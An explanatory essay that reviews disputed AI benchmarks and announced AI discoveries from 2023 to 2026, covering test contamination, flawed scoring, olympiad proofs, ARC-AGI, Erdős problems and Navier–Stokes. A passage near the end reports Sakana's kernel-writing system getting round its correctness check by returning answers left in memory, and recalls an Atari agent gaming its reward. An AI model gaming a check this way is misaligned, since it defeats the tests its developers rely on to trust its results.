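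*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat the people on false beliefs and hints, but did badly at recognising when somebody had said something tactless by accident. It would not say whether the speaker had known the awkward fact. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it did very well, so the original question had led to a false dismissal of its ability. Llama 2, a model from Meta, had appeared to beat the people on the original question, but this was a false alarm, because further tests showed that it tended to answer that the speaker had not known, whatever the story.

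### Hype that comes true a year later

The statistician Gelman (2026), in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, describes a pattern that fits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 well. A company says its AI can do something it can't, and a year later the AI can do it, or nearly. He contrasts this with hype about subliminal smiley faces shifting political attitudes, or about the blood-testing company Theranos, where the claims never came true. Part of the reason for the difference is that large teams of engineers are paid to improve AI, while human psychology does not improve from one year to the next.

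Gelman's example of a failure comes from the economist Gary Smith, who told an OpenAI chatbot about a new version of noughts and crosses in which the players first turn the grid by 90 degrees. Turning the grid doesn't change it, but the chatbot gave him long advice on whether a left or a right turn would be harder for experts. Readers commenting on Gelman's post report that newer models answer at least some of these trick questions correctly, although the fast version of Google's Gemini 3 failed one that its slower reasoning version got right when asked again.

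Gelman says this "often" happens but does not count cases, and Watson for Oncology is a clear exception. The early claims are still premature, and a hospital needs a system to work when it buys it. But his observation is a good reason to put a date on any claim or doubt about AI.

Critics have another explanation for why newer models pass tests that older ones failed. Developers can write correct answers to published failures and train the next model on them. Marcus argues that generative AI can memorise anything, so success on a prompt that has been public for years proves little. This is a fair worry, and Gelman himself assumes that companies work on the failures Smith finds, though he thinks they look for general fixes as well as patches. Training on the critics' articles alone would probably not be enough because, as one reader of the GPT-4 post pointed out, those articles mostly contain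 the wrong answers.

To separate the two explanations, a tester can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones, keep them private, and give both sets to an old model and a new one. Suppose the old model gets 20% of each set right, which confirms that the sets are equally hard. If the new model gets 90% of the published questions right but only 25% of the new ones, its developers have mostly fixed its answers to the published questions. If it gets 90% of both sets right, it has gained the ability. If it gets 60% of the new questions right, both explanations are partly right.

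Few of the tests in these disputes were so careful. A reader reworded a couple of Marcus's old prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, but that is a tiny sample. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) repeated 17 requests for pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. ChatGPT had failed 11 of them in November 2024 and failed only four of those in July 2025, but all 17 were already online. It also failed the one new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible. Davis had added this request after watching ChatGPT struggle with pedals, so it was harder than a typical one on the list.

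Marcus's prompt for five figures on a stage was also new, but it was much more complicated than anything in Alexander's bet, so GPT-4o could have failed because the prompt was too hard just as easily as because it relied on memorised answers. Marcus also asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee and a red basketball rested on it. This is a better comparison because it is new and about as complicated as the prompts in the bet, and Marcus reports that GPT-4o got it right.

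## Disputed tests of machine reasoning, 2023–2026

Most disputes over single prompts involved no new questions comparable to the old ones. From 2023, researchers ran larger tests of whether language models could reason, but several of these tests were flawed. One gave GPT-4 an undeserved perfect score, and another marked models as failing when they did not solve puzzles that had no solution.

### A perfect score at MIT

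In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could get every question right in a test drawn from MIT's degree courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The researchers had collected 4,550 questions and picked 288 without images as the test. GPT-4 alone scored 90%. It then got further tries at the questions it had missed, first with worked examples in the prompt, then with requests to reason step by step, to criticise its own answer and to answer as an expert. The score rose to 93%, 95%, 97% and finally 100%.

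Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper the next morning and doubted its method within an hour. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they compared GPT-4 to "a student who was fed the answers to a test". For each question, the program had looked up similar questions and put them in the prompt with their solutions. Some were almost identical to the question GPT-4 was supposed to solve.

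The perfect score should itself have been a warning. Wccftech (2023) reports that the students found 10 unsolvable questions among the 288, so a solver with no leaked answers should have scored at most 278, or about 96.5%.

Retries inflated the score too. GPT-4 marked its own answers against the official solutions, and the program prompted it again whenever it marked an answer wrong. The code, which the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2023) reprinted, allowed up to 15 answers per question. About 16% of the test was multiple choice. On a question with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer about 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

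The students reran 96 of the questions with a plain prompt, and they and some volunteer experts marked the answers. About 58% were right and 32% wrong, with the rest invalid or mostly right. These marks were provisional, but a Swiss study found a similar result. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions from 50 courses at the technical university EPFL, using eight kinds of prompt. GPT-4 averaged 65.8%, but the figure rose 19 points, to 85.1%, when a question counted as solved if any of the eight prompts had worked.

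Iddo Drori, the co-author who had posted the MIT paper, withdrew it after nine days. Three other co-authors, all MIT professors, said he had posted it without the consent of many co-authors, and added, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The students had been more careful, showing only that the paper did not support its claim and leaving open what GPT-4 could do.

The claim now looks premature. A committee at MIT (2026) concluded that AI can produce credible solutions to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum". This is the judgement of teachers rather than a test score, but they had good reason to wish it were false.

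A fair test in 2023 would have removed the broken questions, kept near-copies of the test questions out of the prompts, and fixed the number of attempts in advance. People would have marked the answers, and the program would have received no feedback on which were wrong until the end.

### School mathematics, rewritten

GSM8k, published by OpenAI in 2021, contains about 8,500 school math word problems. A typical one asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. By 2024 leading models were scoring above 90%, but the questions and answers had been online for three years, so part of the score could be due to models having seen them in training.

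Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much prior exposure to the problems had raised models' scores on GSM8k, an existing arithmetic test. Their company, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The new problems closely matched the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predated GSM8k did about equally badly on both sets.

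| Model | GSM8k (public) | GSM1k (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

Chance can produce a gap of a point or two in samples of this size, so the last four models' scores show no sign of inflation. The first four models' scores do show signs of it, but even Yi-6B-Chat, which fell furthest, kept more than four-fifths of its score on problems it could not have seen. Accepting the full public scores meant overrating these small models by six to eight points, a much smaller mistake than thinking they had only memorised answers.

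Contamination accounts for only part of the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, which suggests they had seen it, tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was just 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data, yet showed almost no gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by training on problems written to resemble the test or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

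GPT-4's clean result applies only to this test. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a programming test in which GPT-4 did exceptionally well on problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

GSM1k is close to exemplary as a check for contamination, but its automatic marking introduced errors. The program marked right answers wrong if they were in an unexpected format. The model DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8k with the standard prompt and 76.0% with a prompt that used different examples and wording, a difference seven times the largest drop in the table. The main findings held when people reread some other models' answers, but a fair test should include this check for every model whose score looks odd.

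### Five small kiwis

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead copy steps from their training data.

Changing names and numbers made little difference to the best models. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original problems and the altered ones. The paper also treated variation between the 50 versions as a sign of fragility, but the scores of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, varied no more than chance would predict. Gemma scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. If a model has a 79% chance of solving any problem, which is about Gemma's average, its score on 100 problems will have a standard deviation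 of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

The results of the other main experiment are harder to explain away. The researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's score fell to 63%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 95% to 77%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 84% to 18%.

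These models had evidently learned that a number in a word problem is usually there to be used. People learn this too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 French schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and 76 of them calculated an age from the numbers. Adults would still probably do better than GPT-4o on the kiwi problem, but nobody can say how much better because the Apple researchers tested no people.

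The result is good evidence that the models of 2024 were easily distracted, but weak evidence that they could not reason. A model that could only copy steps would not have solved 63% of problems designed to mislead it. A fairer test would have given the same problems to people, kept the new numbers as easy to work with as the old ones, and included a version stating explicitly that small kiwis count. If a model got that version right, its trouble would be with interpreting the question rather than with arithmetic.

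### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next paper on reasoning, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), attracted much more attention. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave four kinds of puzzle to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The team could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces. Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but every model's accuracy collapsed to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Many people took this as proof that the models' reasoning was fake.

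One of the puzzles, river crossing, was impossible at larger sizes, but the test still scored models as having failed it. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The larger versions used a boat that holds three people, and with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a grant-making foundation, pointed this out within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude. He later said that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its point about the boat was correct.

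The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi is more complicated. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. The models had to list every move, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong.

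The table is based on an assumed ten tokens per written move. The last two columns show how often a solver would produce a perfect list if it got each move right 99.9% or 99.5% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect at 99.9% per move | Perfect at 99.5% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | about 0 |
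| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 |

Apple's researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens, so no model could have written out the answer for 15 disks. But that limit does not explain why the models were already failing at ten disks, where the list of moves would have fitted easily. Occasional slips might explain those failures. A solver that makes one mistake in every 200 moves would usually succeed with five disks and almost always fail with ten, even if it reasoned the same way in both cases. Some models also stopped early and said that the full list would be too long.

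Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote it correctly. This shows they knew the method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the program appears in many textbooks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), a Spanish team instead let models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time. The models still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. When the team used only river-crossing puzzles that had solutions, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

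In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues reported a much longer solution in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave a small OpenAI model the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several sampled answers. The model solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Voting works because random errors rarely match. The model could evidently carry out each step, though people had supplied the strategy and split up the work.

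Part of Apple's finding still holds. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one go, even when the prompt spelled it out. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, when one would expect them to need more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a three-pair river crossing that can be solved in 11 moves, though it could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Neither an impossible puzzle nor a long answer explains that failure. Apple's researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river crossing in training.

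The number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty, since models could fail a puzzle that took 11 moves and solve one with 100 pairs. A better experiment would have varied length and difficulty separately, checked that every puzzle had a solution that fit within the limit, reported how far each model got before its first mistake, and had some people write out 1,023 moves by hand for comparison.

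### From under 5% to a gold medal

Most tests of models on contest mathematics had used problems with numerical answers, which a program can mark. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT tested proofs instead in *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025). They gave several leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, too soon for the models to have trained on them. Expert markers graded the proofs as they would a student's. Every model averaged less than 5% of the available marks.

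The test was well designed, and the markers found real faults, including unjustified steps and claims that a difficult part was obvious. Some models put a boxed final answer where the problem asked for none, probably because they were trained on problems with numerical answers. The paper concluded that current models were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning. Within days the team added Google's newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 24%.

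That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models worked in ordinary language under the contestants' time limit and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, and OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own. A company can keep quiet about a failure, so two announced successes are little evidence of how often such models fail. But both companies published the proofs, so mathematicians could check them.

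*Proof or Bluff?* is therefore a clear case of a doubt that was overtaken, in less than four months. Better models were only part of the reason. The ETH group also tested public models on the July problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 31%, short of a bronze medal. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then built a system in which the same model repeatedly checked and corrected its own proofs, and it solved five of the six problems. They first told it to try induction on one problem and coordinate geometry on another, which is real help, but later got the same result without the hints.

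The same model scored 31% or a likely gold depending on how people used it. Both results are accurate. The 31% describes what an ordinary user would have got that week, and the likely gold describes what the model could do with a great deal of checking. By 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems, which is a much harder test than an olympiad.

Comparing the March and July results properly would require giving the old and new models the same unseen problems, number of attempts and time to check their work. Markers would also need to grade the models' proofs mixed in with students' scripts, without knowing which were which.

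### A test with three versions

ARC-AGI began as an attempt to rule out memorised answers. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently someone acquires new skills, so a test should use tasks that nobody has practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the second follows from the first by some rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

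*Summits and Goalposts*, by the blogger gus1365199, puts the best models before OpenAI's o3 at around 5% on the first version of the ARC-AGI test, while people scored close to the maximum. In late 2024 o3 reached about 80%. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in early 2025, on which o3 scored about 3%, and leading models took roughly a year to approach human level. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games whose goals the solver has to discover by exploring. That spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Scores on the first two versions rose so fast that these figures are a poor guide to how any later model will perform.

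gus1365199 argues that the test designers are not moving the goalposts, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to fit what they had already seen. On this view, a new test is fair if its designers say in advance what passing it would show, as Chollet's team did with exploration and planning. It is unfair if its only purpose is to protect the belief that AI isn't intelligent.

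That seems right about the designers, but it doesn't settle how other people should read the scores. Anyone who said in 2020 that solving ARC puzzles would require real abstraction should either credit o3 with some abstraction or explain how it solved them without any. Moving on to the third version does neither. A score near zero on a new version is also less informative than it looks, because the designers aim each version at tasks current models do badly. Marcus and Davis ran into the same problem when they kept only the questions that GPT-3 had already failed.

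Rising scores can mislead too. OpenAI used many of the public ARC puzzles to train the version of o3 it announced. That version scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. The version released to customers in April 2025 scored at most 53% in the organisers' tests. *H-ARC*, the study of online workers, put the average person's score at about 64% on one public set of the original puzzles, well below "close to the maximum".

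For a fair comparison, the organisers would have to report the cost of each score and how much each solver had practised on similar puzzles, and test a sample of ordinary people under the same rules. They could also include tasks that current models are expected to pass, so that the score measured more than the designers' skill at finding weaknesses.

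## Announced discoveries and feats, false and real, 2023–2026

When a company announces that its AI has discovered something, there is no answer key as there is for a benchmark, so people have to check whether the result is right, whether it is new and whether the AI produced it. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced ten mathematical solutions that were correct but already known. Within a year, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

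### Ten solutions from old papers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in more than 1,000 papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began listing them on a website, at first for his own use, and marked each one open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper with a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those solutions were years old and had just been rediscovered or verified.

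In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to an existing solution. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

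OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck described one of these finds accurately on 11 October, joking that GPT-5 had solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". A few days later Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that he also called them "open for decades". Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained what "open" meant on his site. Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that objections arrived within hours and that Bubeck deleted a similar claim of his own the next day.

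This false alarm ended faster than most because the man who had written the word "open" was there to explain what he meant by it, and anyone could look up the old papers.

Some critics then underrated what GPT-5 had done. Landymore wrote that it seemed to have copied "someone else's homework", but nobody had known where to find the solutions. An old solution can be very hard to find if its author used different terms or had never heard of Erdős's question. Google's Gemini later found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author had solved it unknowingly. A search for Erdős's name would probably have missed it. GPT-5 could match a question to a theorem that answered it, which is a useful ability, though not the one Weil's post suggested.

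### From old proofs to new ones

The mistake happened again that December. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. It made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said that, as far as they knew, it was the first open Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

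By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Google DeepMind soon ran Gemini on 700 problems marked open and reported new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine more. At that time, when an AI was said to have settled an "open" Erdős problem, the solution had more likely than not already been published.

Even mathematicians who set out to find unpublished problems can overlook work that is already online. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians posed ten problems from their own unpublished work, after checking that language models did not answer them correctly. Somebody soon found a partial proof of one on an archived copy of a group member's website.

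Howlett wrote that month that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math", which was a reasonable description of the public results. On 20 May, 97 days later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's *unit distance conjecture*, which dates from 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that for large *n* it stays below *n*^1.01, *n*^1.001 and every other fixed power above 1. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to find arrangements in which the number of pairs exceeds some fixed power above 1.

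Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Timothy Gowers, said he would have recommended the result "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to a leading journal. The announcement came seven months after Weil's, from the same company and about the same list of problems. Anyone who ignored OpenAI's mathematics because of the first claim would have been wrong about the second. The companion paper was a much better guide to the second claim than the company's record, because nobody outside OpenAI had checked the October claim before it was announced.

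### Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, proves that it can, with speeds becoming infinite after a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and the company's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to put it in a form a computer could check.

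In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid, which the prize problem allows. Many mathematicians also wanted to know whether the flow can break down without a force. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc* and the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc*. In larger grids, both are sums of products that take one number from every row and column. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 quintillion of these products. Because of the minus signs, a standard method can compute the determinant in a few thousand steps without listing them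 all. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, even with the best method. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is, and people contributed a great deal to some of these solutions. But no plausible change to the ranking would make the rise from a record of four in a year to 32 in six months look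 ordinary.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

One way to play down these results is to say that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single exception refutes a conjecture that every object of some kind has a certain property. A machine that tries thousands of candidates needs only one to work, so finding a counterexample might take more trial and error than insight.

In August 2026, Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had proved difficult theorems too, but that almost all of the most famous problems it had solved were solved by finding counterexamples. These included the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials.

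He also showed that "counterexample" is hard to define. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some number *N* is a sum of three primes. *N* could formally be called a counterexample to the claim that there are exceptions beyond every number. No mathematician would describe it that way, because all the work went into the proof about the larger numbers.

By the end of the year there were enough results to count.

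| Set of results | Share that were counterexamples |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 372 results of October 2026 | 21% |
| AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems | about 20% |
| Human results on the same problems, past decade | about 25% |

The October figure comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and the other two come from djbinder. The last row is essential because it shows that people find counterexamples slightly more often than AI does, so a fifth is not a striking share. The two AI counts overlap, so they are not independent. A broader definition than djbinder's would raise the figures for people as well as for machines, and it is hard to see how any definition could justify the word "mainly".

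The doubt may have been right when Gowers discussed it, although the run of counterexamples did not last. He had in mind the two conjectures above and two of the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August, one in group theory and one about colouring networks. If a quarter of all results are counterexamples, the chance that four taken at random would all be counterexamples is 1 in 256. But famous results are not a random sample. A result that overturns a common belief attracts more attention than one that confirms it, and mathematicians had generally believed the unit distance conjecture.

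Several of the largest later results could not have come from finding one odd example. VP ≠ VNP is the claim that no short calculation exists, so its proof has to cover every possible calculation. Likewise, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to show that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. In October OpenAI published a 199-page proof that none of these points lies beyond a certain distance from that line. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction". On 20 November Alpöge, working with unreleased Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

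### Successes per attempt

Announced successes do not show how often AI fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". A few groups, however, have reported how many problems they tried.

| Attempt | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 (0.6%), plus 9 old solutions found |
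| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 (9%), some only in part |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 (3%) |

OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of its 372 problems, which is about 6% of all those it tried. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

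The rows do not form a trend, because the problems differ. Bloom chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August, after AI systems had solved many of the ones they could. One model solved 3% of the 68, and the other four solved none. The result is still useful, because every model had the same problems, the same $300 for each and no human help.

These low rates are compatible with remarkable ability, since a mathematician who solved 6% of 4,000 open problems would be the most productive in history. But someone who gives GPT-6 Astra a single unsolved problem should expect it to fail.

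### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows, whatever the proof's length or author. In early 2025, it took expert markers to find the unjustified steps in AI answers to olympiad problems. Lean would have rejected those steps automatically.

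Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of OpenAI's October results. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs from the whole collection and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. Its natural numbers cannot be negative, for instance, so subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0. The rule that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is therefore false for natural numbers, since (2 − 3) + 3 comes to 3. If someone translated a conjecture carelessly, an AI could refute the translation without refuting the conjecture itself. People guard against this by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The statement of the October result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for error.

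Nor can Lean show that a result is new. A perfect formal proof of problem 333 would still have come decades after Erdős's own.

The argument over Navier–Stokes is about credit, and Lean cannot settle that either. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, with much help from Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes both sides. OpenAI says it began work after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster says information about his and Alpöge's work had reached OpenAI by then. He had also put all his drafts into Codex, and says he got no answer when he asked again whether OpenAI's model had been trained on them. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

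Whether the agents found the idea themselves or picked it up from someone's drafts matters for judging the model as well as for fairness. The proof is correct either way, just as Clever Hans's sums were correct whoever had done the arithmetic. Even the rumour helped somewhat, since it suggested which problems were worth assigning 10,000 agents to. But leaks of this kind don't explain AI's overall record in mathematics. OpenAI released 372 results in October, and nobody has suggested that it had unpublished drafts for all of them.

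Sometimes even the people involved cannot divide the credit between human and AI. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It left out one solution because an author said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine reasoning. Old human ideas also turn up in AI solutions. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, recognised a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative.

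### A fault in the scoring code

A flawed checker can produce a false alarm by itself. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Within about a day, people who ran the published code found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the program it was supposed to replace.

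The fault was in the scoring code, which was meant to reject any kernel that gave a wrong answer. The system had found a way round this check. Some kernels apparently skipped most of the calculation and returned the right answer that the standard program had left in memory. Sakana acknowledged the fault and apologised.

The system had done what its developers rewarded, like the Atari network that nudged the pinball table endlessly. A speed-up of 100 times over code that specialists have spent years tuning should have made Sakana suspicious, just as a perfect score on a test with unsolvable questions should have worried the MIT team. Sakana could easily have checked the result by running the kernels outside the scoring program, on fresh inputs, and comparing the answers.

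### New materials, or old ones

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses software-controlled robots to mix and heat powders. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had attempted 58 new materials in 17 days and made 41 of them. The software identified each product by *X-ray diffraction*, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged.

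Robert Palgrave of University College London objected within days. In January 2024 he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues released a re-analysis of the published patterns, which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the software's matches between pattern and material were poor. The computer predictions that supplied the targets also gave every element its own fixed places in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same places at random. The result is a different material, which chemists may already know. Palgrave and Schoop's team judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this disordered kind.

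Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. His defence is partly valid, because the robots did choose recipes, heat powders and learn from failures. The false alarm concerns only the products. But the claim that made the news was "new materials", and it depended on the weakest part of the system, the software that decided whether an experiment had worked.

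### Human workers and human prompts

The shopping app Nate, founded in 2018, offered to complete a purchase from any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors and told them that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged him with fraud. They allege that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere filled in the orders by hand, and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

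If so, Nate was much like the Turk, with call-centre workers in place of the hidden chess player. Customers could not have found this out by using the app, because an order looks the same whether a person or software enters the address. The evidence was inside the company. Reporters obtained some of it in 2022, and prosecutors obtained more.

Moltbook is a harder case because it did contain AI agents. The site opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days, agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and calling for the end of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

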